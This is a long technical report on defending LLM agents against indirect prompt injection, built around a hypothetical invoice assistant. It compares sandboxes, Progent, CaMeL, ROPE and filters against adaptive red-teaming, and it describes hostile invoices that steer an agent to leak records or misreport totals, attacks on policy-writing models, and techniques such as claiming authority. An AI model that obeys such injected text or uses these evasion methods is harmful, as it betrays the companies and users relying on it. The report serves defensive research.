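The company can give the assistant's code far less access than AgentCore's old defaults did. For each invoice, the company starts a new microVM containing read-only copies of that invoice and the matching purchase order, and an empty folder for results. The microVM has no network access, DNS lookups or credentials. The company limits its memory and running time, and deletes it when the calculation ends. The tools that search the mailbox, open company records and send email run outside the microVM.

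Now suppose the hostile invoice persuades the model to write malicious code.

| What the code tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the payment records | They are not in the microVM |
| Send the purchase order to the attacker | There is no connection and no resolver |
| Steal a password | There is none to steal |
| Change the company's accounts | The code has only copies of two documents |
| Leave a program behind for the next invoice | The company deletes the microVM |
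| Run for ever | The time cap ends it |
| Report a false total | It succeeds |
| Return text that tells the assistant to email the records | The text reaches the model |

Using a separate microVM for each invoice matters because suppliers compete with one another. If the assistant processed 20 invoices in one microVM, hostile code in one supplier's invoice could read the prices in the other 19. Starting 20 microVMs one after another would take 48 seconds, at 2.4 seconds each, but the company could shorten the wait by starting them in advance or at the same time.

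The last two attempts get through because a sandbox has to return a useful result. A schema that accepts only a total and a yes-or-no answer on whether the sums match blocks the text, but it can't verify the total. For routine invoices, the company could avoid the problem by writing the program once and having the assistant supply only the numbers. It would then need a sandbox only for unusual documents that require new code.

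The microVM has no effect on the assistant's email tool, which could still send out the payment records. Putting the entire agent into a larger sandbox would help little, because the company would still have to give the assistant access to the mail server. A sandbox also can't stop the retailer's chatbot from including forbidden text in its replies.

Some newer products try to cover both code and tools. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, checks what an agent has already done before allowing its next command or request to another service, according to *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026). For the invoice assistant, such a check might block an email to a new address once the agent has opened the payment records. This rule restricts tool calls more than where code runs.

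## Limits on tool calls and data flow

The invoice assistant's email tool works outside the sandbox, so the company needs another way to control what the assistant sends. Ordinary software can sit between the model and its tools, check each tool call against a set of rules, and run or refuse it. Even if a malicious invoice gives an attacker full control of the model, the attacker can take only the actions that the rules permit. The hard part is writing rules that permit the assistant's normal work and little else.

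### Least privilege and human approval

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. If the assistant cannot open the payment records, instructions hidden in an invoice cannot make it send them. The company can also narrow the tools it provides. For example, an email tool could accept a supplier number instead of an address and look up the address itself.

But fixed permissions have to cover every job the assistant does. If it emails payment records to the company's external auditor on Fridays, it needs access to those records and permission to email outsiders, and it still has both on Monday when it opens an invoice containing injected instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this dilemma. A policy loose enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while one written for a single task is too narrow for the others.

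The company can instead ask a person to approve risky actions. At 200 tasks a day and ten tool calls per task, approving every call would mean 2,000 decisions, or more than eight hours of work at 15 seconds each. Approving only one outgoing email per task would take 50 minutes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

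Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. Software could allow emails to addresses on file and ask the clerk to approve only the rest. Each request should show where the important details came from, because "this account number comes from the invoice and differs from our records" is much easier to judge than "allow payment?".

### Progent: a policy for each task

Progent gives the agent a new set of permissions for each task. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to check today's invoice from the supplier Hartley Paper against purchase order 4471 and email the supplier the result. The policy might allow the assistant to search for emails from Hartley's address, read order 4471, and send email to Hartley. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message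 and can continue the task.

A language model writes this policy from the clerk's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any untrusted text. Some tasks need more permissions later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. After opening the email, the agent finds that it also has to read other emails and post a summary on Slack.

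Progent therefore lets a model propose changes to the policy during the task. The model first decides whether a change might be needed, without access to the tool's result. If it decides that one might be, it reads the result and writes a new policy. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P*′ automatically only when

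*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, which the company can leave to a person, to fixed rules, or to an automatic yes or no. Hostile text may fool the model that proposes the change, but it cannot widen the agent's permissions unless somebody or something approves.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that clean utility stayed about the same. In their AutoDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered clean utility on AgentDojo by up to seven percentage points, depending on the model.

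Shi and colleagues measured these attack rates while approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee gives no protection in that setting, so the low rates mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. Without any updates, the initial policy already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers or accept a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which would keep the reviewer's workload small on tasks like AgentDojo's.

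*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may loosen a policy during an update. The solver prevents this loosening only if the approver rejects the looser policy.

### Attacking the model that writes the policy

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (June 2026) tested Progent with a much weaker policy writer, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, which also served as the agent. They used an attack they designed, which presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step of the task to try to get the policy writer to add it to the permissions. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with every attacker goal in that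 setting, and repeated everything three times.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack on the policy writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

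Progent remained effective with a small model, and the attack on the policy writer did no better overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the politer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The differences between the two attacks are small in absolute terms, with 13 successes against 5 in 120 runs on Slack and 4 against 8 in 216 runs in banking. The office tasks can't be used to compare the attacks, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence.

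Narisetty and colleagues call their attack adaptive because they designed it around Progent, but they used a single hand-written template and did not try an attack that stays within the permitted tools. Shi and colleagues had earlier tried three attacks on the update step with GPT-4o, including one that used automated search, and found only small increases. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what a persistent attacker could do.

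The drawbacks were much greater than in Shi and colleagues' tests. The agent completed far fewer tasks under attack, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, did not measure how well the agent completed tasks when it was not under attack. A company that wants to save money with a small policy writer should therefore worry at least as much about blocked work as about successful attacks.

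### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

Progent lets the agent choose its next step after reading an invoice and then checks the choice. A stricter design fixes the steps before the agent reads the invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

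| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | Change the details of a planned call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
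| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which software then runs on the untrusted text | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

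Map-reduce suits a task like finding this month's invoices in a folder and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but they can't make the agent open other files.

In the dual-model design, the privileged model can use an extracted value without receiving its text. For example, it can request the email address in a document and receive only a placeholder, such as VAR1. It can then request an email to VAR1, and ordinary software fills in the address when it makes the call. An instruction hidden in the address field never reaches the model that controls the tools, but the email may still go to an address that the attacker chose.

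### The hostile invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this remaining problem by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the company also lets the invoice assistant make payments, and the clerk writes: "Check the invoice that Hartley Paper sent today against purchase order 4471. If the totals match, pay the order's total to the account we have on file and email the supplier a confirmation."

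A privileged model, which reads this request but not the invoice, plans the task by writing a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts its total, opens order 4471 and compares the two totals. If they match, it makes the payment and sends the confirmation.

**The quarantined model.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the invoice, it passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools and must return a single number. If the invoice contains a command to email out the payment records, the command may make the model return a wrong number, but it can't do anything else. The program has no step that opens the payment records, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

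The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so an attacker can't remove a label by having the model reword or reformat the text.

| Value | Source | Trusted for a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Clerk's request | Yes |
| Order total | Company's purchase orders | Yes |
| Hartley's account number and email address | Company's supplier file | Yes |
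| Invoice total | Invoice, through the quarantined model | No |

Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool's name, the details of the call and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids a money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Hartley's payment passes because both come from the company's own records. For the confirmation email, the policy can also check that the recipient is allowed to read everything in it. If the clerk had mistakenly asked for payment records to go to Hartley, this check could stop them from being sent.

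The invoice can still affect whether and when the payment is made. A false total makes the comparison fail and delays the payment. A fraudster who knows the correct total could trigger the payment with a fake invoice, but the money would go to the real Hartley Paper.

The wording of the clerk's request can determine whether the payment goes through. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the account shown on the invoice, the account number carries the invoice's label and the policy blocks the payment, even if Hartley really has changed banks. If the clerk leaves out the order number and the program takes it from the invoice, the order total also depends on the invoice. A strict policy would block this ordinary payment, so the company would have to write an exception or ask the clerk.

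### What CaMeL guarantees

Under the right conditions, CaMeL can guarantee, as no classifier can, that an invoice will not add a step to the plan or supply the recipient or amount of a payment, however an attacker words it.

These limits work only if the request is trustworthy and the policy and labels are correct. If a clerk pastes in a supplier's message that contains an attack, the privileged model receives the attacker's words as if they were the clerk's own. If another system updates the supplier file automatically from incoming emails, a fraudster's account number could end up there with a trusted label.

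The permitted actions must also be harmless however an attacker manipulates them. If the plan includes emailing a colleague a summary of the invoice, the policy may correctly allow the colleague's address even though the summary contains a link to a fraudulent website.

Information can also leak without appearing in any tool call's details. If a program opens a web page only when a confidential price exceeds a certain level, the page's owner learns something about the price from the visit. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system, one through an indirect dependency like this and one through errors an attacker provokes.

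Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. A company also has to rebuild its agent around CaMeL's interpreter, whereas it can add Progent to an existing agent.

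CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so if a plan is bound to fail at the payment step, all the earlier work is wasted. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps, then uses a model checker to search every path through the map for violations of rules about the order of steps. For the invoice assistant, one rule might require a comparison of totals before every payment. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of that path and a request for a corrected plan. It simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

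### ROPE: different trusted sources for different tasks

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, keep the idea of checking a value's origin but let the agent choose its steps as it goes. ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) accepts three sources for sensitive details such as a payment's recipient:

- the user's request and the user's own verified identity
- content from a sender whom the user named and whose identity the platform has verified
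- protected fields in the user's own records.

Before deployment, the company lists each tool that can change or send something, marks the sensitive details in that tool's calls and sets a default rule for each detail. For each task, a language model called the router adjusts these rules after reading the request and other trusted information, but no tool results. It might allow a meeting's title to come from Carol's email because the user asked for "the meeting Carol described". Ordinary software then labels everything the agent reads and checks every sensitive detail before a call goes ahead. The detail must appear whole in an accepted source, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not authorise evil.com.

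The company could require the account number for the Hartley invoice to come from its own records. If it accepted any verified email from Hartley instead, ROPE would block a fraudster writing from another address, but not one who had broken into Hartley's mailbox.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a detail protected by these origin rules, and that rewording the attack doesn't change ROPE's decision about a given value. The proof assumes that the platform's identity marks are accurate, that the protected records contain only trusted values, and that the company's list includes every dangerous tool and detail. It doesn't cover free text, such as the body of an email, and ROPE doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent towards the wrong value in a trusted source.

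ROPE was tested against a fixed attack on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks, many of which require the agent to change its plan along the way.

| Agent model | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, ROPE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
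| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

The reduction in attacks is very large, but so is the loss of ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed 22 tasks instead of 28. On AgentDojo, attack success with ROPE was higher, at 3.7 to 4.6% on three models, mainly because some attacks there need no sensitive detail that ROPE can check.

The router has to be a capable model, and these results used Claude Opus 4.8. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router and GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success on AgentDyn rose from 0.3% to 5.8%, because the router loosened far more rules. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule reduced attack success to zero with every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15.0 to 18.3% of tasks. As with Progent, using a cheaper model to write the rules greatly reduces how much useful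 work the agent completes.

### When the request leaves the details open

Like input filters, all these systems work best when the user says exactly what should happen. In one of ROPE's test tasks, the agent has to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, where an attacker could have changed it, so ROPE blocks the payment. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked a call, 83 failed because a needed value came only from a source that an attacker could have changed.

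A rule loose enough to allow the electricity payment would also allow a fraudulent one. When Ma and colleagues accepted any value the agent had encountered, GPT-4o-mini completed 35.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, but the attack success rate rose to 30.6%. Requiring every value to appear in the request stopped the attacks, but the agent then completed only 18.3% of tasks.

Open-ended tasks are harder still for CaMeL. It completed none in Ma and colleagues' AgentDyn tests with any of the four models, so its attack success rate of zero is little evidence that it resists attacks. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, so better policies might help it complete more tasks. Progent completed at most 10% of the same tasks.

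Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like these the deepest open problem for this kind of defence. Their example is an assistant that must read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The assistant cannot do this unless the untrusted text affects its action. Developers usually respond by asking the user to approve the action, but this brings back approval fatigue and lets the attacker try to trick the user into approving.

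A company can avoid part of the problem by making its requests more specific. For example, ordinary software could match each invoice to an open order and start a separate task that names the supplier, the order and the permitted payment, instead of a clerk writing "deal with today's invoices". The clerk would then handle only the invoices that don't match. This takes more work to set up, and it works better for accounts departments than for general-purpose assistants.

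### Attacks that only seek text

Progent, CaMeL and ROPE, like a sandbox, do not stop a jailbreak meant only to get a forbidden reply, because there is no tool call to block. Shi and colleagues explicitly say that Progent is not meant to stop attacks on an agent's text output.

Indirect prompt injection can exploit the same gap. Of the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks, 23 made a travel agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply to the user. Similarly, a hostile invoice could make the assistant tell the clerk that the totals match, and the clerk might then pay the invoice by hand.

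Two of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs can restrict what a chatbot writes, but they also make it less useful. An action selector that answers only with prepared responses, such as a link to the customer's last order, cannot write weapon instructions or answer questions nobody anticipated. Context minimisation allows a little more freedom. In their example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database search, and software deletes the message before the model writes its reply from the search results. This removes the customer's arguments for a discount, along with anything else in the message that the search did not capture.

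## Adversarial testing and what it shows about each control

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from fixed attacks, and a control can do well against those by recognising familiar wording. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is more demanding because attackers learn from each failure and try again. Controls that depend on a model's reading of the text have done badly in such tests. Restricting what an agent can do has worked much better, although some restrictions also block a lot of ordinary work.

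### How a company runs a test

Testers first need a scope. For the invoice assistant, the company would list the places where an outsider's text can enter, such as email bodies, attachments and scanned images. It would also list the outcomes that count as a breach, such as payment records leaving the company or a payment going to an account that is not on file. The testers should attack a copy of the service with invented records, so that a successful attack harms nobody. The copy needs the same model, system message, tools and filter settings as the live service, because a difference in any of these can change the result.

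The company should also decide in advance how to score an attack, especially a jailbreak, where the score depends on a judgement of the chatbot's reply. Testers often use models as judges, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool these models. The researchers checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Deciding how much to tell the testers is harder, because a real attacker could be a fraudster who knows nothing about the assistant's filters or a former employee who knows all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. This finds more weaknesses, but a successful attack then proves only that the weakness exists, and an outsider might never find it.

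*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model with an intermediate level of access to its target. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It usually saw the user's latest message and the text it was replacing, and it could try a limited number of attacks on the target before submitting one. Sometimes it also saw everything the target did in response. A fraudster who had bought the same invoice software could learn about as much.

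Software can automate much of the attacking by generating attacks, scoring the results and using the most promising attempts to write new ones. One such tool is Microsoft's PyRIT, which has separate components for the target, the set of prompts, the attack strategy, the scoring and the memory of earlier attempts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

People are still useful for deciding what to attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites lessons about the importance of human judgement from tests of more than 100 products, and mentions PyRIT as a tool for recurring tasks. For example, a person might notice that an assistant treats anything laid out like a purchase order as trusted, and software could then try 500 variations overnight.

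A search can be expensive because every attempt is a full run of the agent. With 50 scenarios and up to 500 attempts at each, the invoice assistant might run 25,000 times, which would cost $1,250 at five cents a run.

The company has to test again whenever it changes the model, the system message, the tools or a filter. Rerunning old attacks takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but finding new weaknesses requires a new search. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. Testing only tool results would have shown an improvement and missed this problem.

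### Twelve defences against a very strong attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four methods:

- *Gradient methods* use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help the attack. One well-known version makes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens.
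- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks do well.
- *Search* has a language model write variations of the best attacks so far.
- *Human testing* took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Defences that only change the prompt hardly helped. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both kept attack success as low as about 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised it above 95% for both. Competitors also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. RPO, an automatically optimised prompt meant to prevent jailbreaks, failed 96 to 98% of the time.

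Training a model on known attacks did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against two other training methods, StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three screening classifiers (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One read like a routine company note about record-keeping, and a classifier strict enough to flag it would also flag many legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

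The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it works, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge. Data Sentinel, which checks whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret word, failed in every case.

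These attackers had advantages that most fraudsters lack. After each attempt against a classifier, the search attack received the classifier's verdict and confidence score. The researchers also allowed the attacks a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken regardless of effort. They mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They did not test systems like Progent and CaMeL, which limit an agent's tool calls.

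In a subset of scenarios, the competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. This compares the combined efforts of many people with a single program, but it was a good argument for using human testers in 2025.

Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack a group of models while they learned to resist it. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that it found more successful attacks than human testers in scenarios from a public competition, which differed from those it had trained on. GPT-5.5, without this training, roughly matched the human testers with a single attack. Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for GPT-Red, so other companies have to use weaker tools.

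### Ten defences against a cheaper attacker

In *AutoDojo* (June 2026), Ma and colleagues tested whether a defence that fails against unlimited effort can still stop an attacker of modest means. The attacker can plant text in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, and learns only how many times the attack worked, which a fraudster could find out by counting the payments that arrive. The attacker doesn't know which defence the company uses, what the user asked for or why an attempt failed.

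The search starts from existing attacks. In each round, a language model reads a ranking of the attempts so far, suggests why some worked, and writes one new version. After six rounds, the attacker keeps the best new version. Six rounds involve more than six attempts because the planted text has to work for several user requests, and the software tries each version on all of them.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. In this test, the "reminder" defence puts a sentence before each tool result telling the agent not to obey instructions in that result. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request and has a language model check any departure from the plan.

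| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
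| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stops the fixed attack every time but lets through more than a quarter of the revised ones. It also stops the agent from doing 13 of the 38 tasks it could do without a defence. DataFilter lets the agent do nearly all its ordinary tasks, but its attack success rate nearly triples when the attacks are revised. DRIFT's rate more than doubles but is still low.

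The revised attacks did no better than the fixed one against Progent, CaMeL and ROPE. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 15 of the 57 ordinary tasks. It completed 36 with Progent and 34 with ROPE, making these two the best compromises in the table. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its results need outside confirmation.

Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent running on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, and replayed each one once with a defence in place. Of 351 injections, 7.7% worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. They did not adapt the injections to the defences, so a determined attacker could succeed more often. Clean utility fell by 18 to 32 percentage points, much more than in the table.

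In some rows of the table, the fixed attack did better than the revised one because Ma and colleagues required the final version to be new, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would reuse the old one, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may also be too low. To save money, the researchers ran the search against versions of these defences that used a cheaper language model, then scored the attacks against versions that used GPT-4o.

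The fixed attack succeeded 51.7% of the time against spotlighting here, compared with about 1% in Nasr and colleagues' test. Both tests used AgentDojo and marked text with delimiters, so the gap probably comes from differences in the agent's model and other settings. Neither figure is much help in predicting how well spotlighting would work in another company's agent.

Attack success against PIGuard rose only modestly with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Replacing the model that wrote the attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-Flash reduced attack success only to 26.2%. Giving the attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure lowered it to 23.4%. The model's attacks then focused on getting past the filter and were less likely to persuade the agent.

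The choice of attack greatly affected the measured success rate. With the same number of agent runs, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time against DataFilter, while the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a low attack success rate from adaptive testing if it used a weak attack.

On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of 60 tasks without a defence and 26 with ROPE, but only four with Progent and one with Protect AI's detector. The attack success rate against ROPE was only 2.9% after six rounds.

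### Vague requests

Vague requests also weaken filters other than PIGuard. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with Protect AI's detector. After six rounds, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when the request was fully specified, 18.5% when a document supplied details such as the amount, and 45.8% when the document determined what to do. The corresponding rates were 20.5%, 38.2% and 54.2% with DataFilter, and 32.3%, 60.5% and 79.2% without a defence.

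The rates for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed below 11% in every group. For many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, so an injection could not make the agent change or send anything. This restriction may also stop the agent from carrying out a genuine to-do list. In AgentDyn, vaguer requests also led to more successful attacks in the GitHub and shopping tasks, but not in the everyday tasks, where the undefended agent obeyed more than 66% of injections however precise the request was.

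Testers of the invoice assistant should therefore use requests that clerks actually type. If every test request names the supplier, the order and the amount, a filter could look several times safer than it is.

### How much of the resistance comes from the model

A low attack success rate can come from the model's own resistance to the attacks rather than from the defence, so testers have to run the same attacks with and without the defence. Ma and colleagues did this for all five models, and the PIGuard results illustrate the difference well.

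| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PIGuard | Clean utility, no defence | Clean utility, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

After six rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard had reduced successful attacks from seven to three (0.8%) in 389 cases, and completed tasks from 40 to 27 out of 57. A vendor could advertise the 0.8% without mentioning that almost all of the resistance came from Anthropic's training. Stopping four more attacks might still matter if each could empty a bank account, but few companies would accept losing a third of the tasks the assistant would otherwise complete.

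Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 with no added defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios. Their own adaptive attacker broke 6, with up to 529 attempts at each scenario, and none of the others broke more than 5. Against Qwen3.6-35B, the fixed attack broke 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker broke 84.1%.

The result for Haiku 5.5 is impressive, but it doesn't show the most that attackers can do. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker ran on Qwen3.6-35B, which is far from the strongest model available. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which was trained much more heavily, found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. They call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model at that point, but say robustness is far from solved.

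Anthropic publishes more figures than most developers. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's tests.

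The browser result may partly reflect the software around the model, so a company that connects Opus 5 to its own browser tool may see a different rate. In tests of an older model, Opus 4.6, the type of work made a far bigger difference than the safeguards did. VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

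Attacks also succeed more often when they can be repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one very strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% and 99%, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. This may not be the test Gray Swan used for Opus 5, so the two sets of figures can't show exactly how much the models have improved.

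A company should therefore first test its model without added controls. If the model already resists nearly all attacks, a text filter can stop few more, and the main concern is how much ordinary work it blocks. Limits on tools are easier to justify because they reduce what the rare successful attack can do.

### Many attacks, few techniques

A test with thousands of attacks can still be narrow, because an automated attacker that finds a successful attack tends to repeat it with small changes. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, note that many defences first reported as effective later showed limited robustness on more diverse data and attacks.

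Damianakis and Psounis measured this narrowness by sorting injections into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority, switching language or imitating the format of a conversation. Their attacker writes an injection for each subtype of every technique and then revises the ones that fail. Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, it succeeded with 31 of the techniques. Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios but with only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes involved claiming some kind of authority. Climbing the Hill is better for finding out whether an agent can be broken, but a developer who repaired only the weaknesses it found could miss many others.

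They also cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to a single technique, imitating turns in a conversation. The general attacker could also use this technique but evidently did not explore it fully. The 60% therefore overstated the model's resistance, since a real attacker needs only one technique that works.

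Narrow attacks are also poor training material. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

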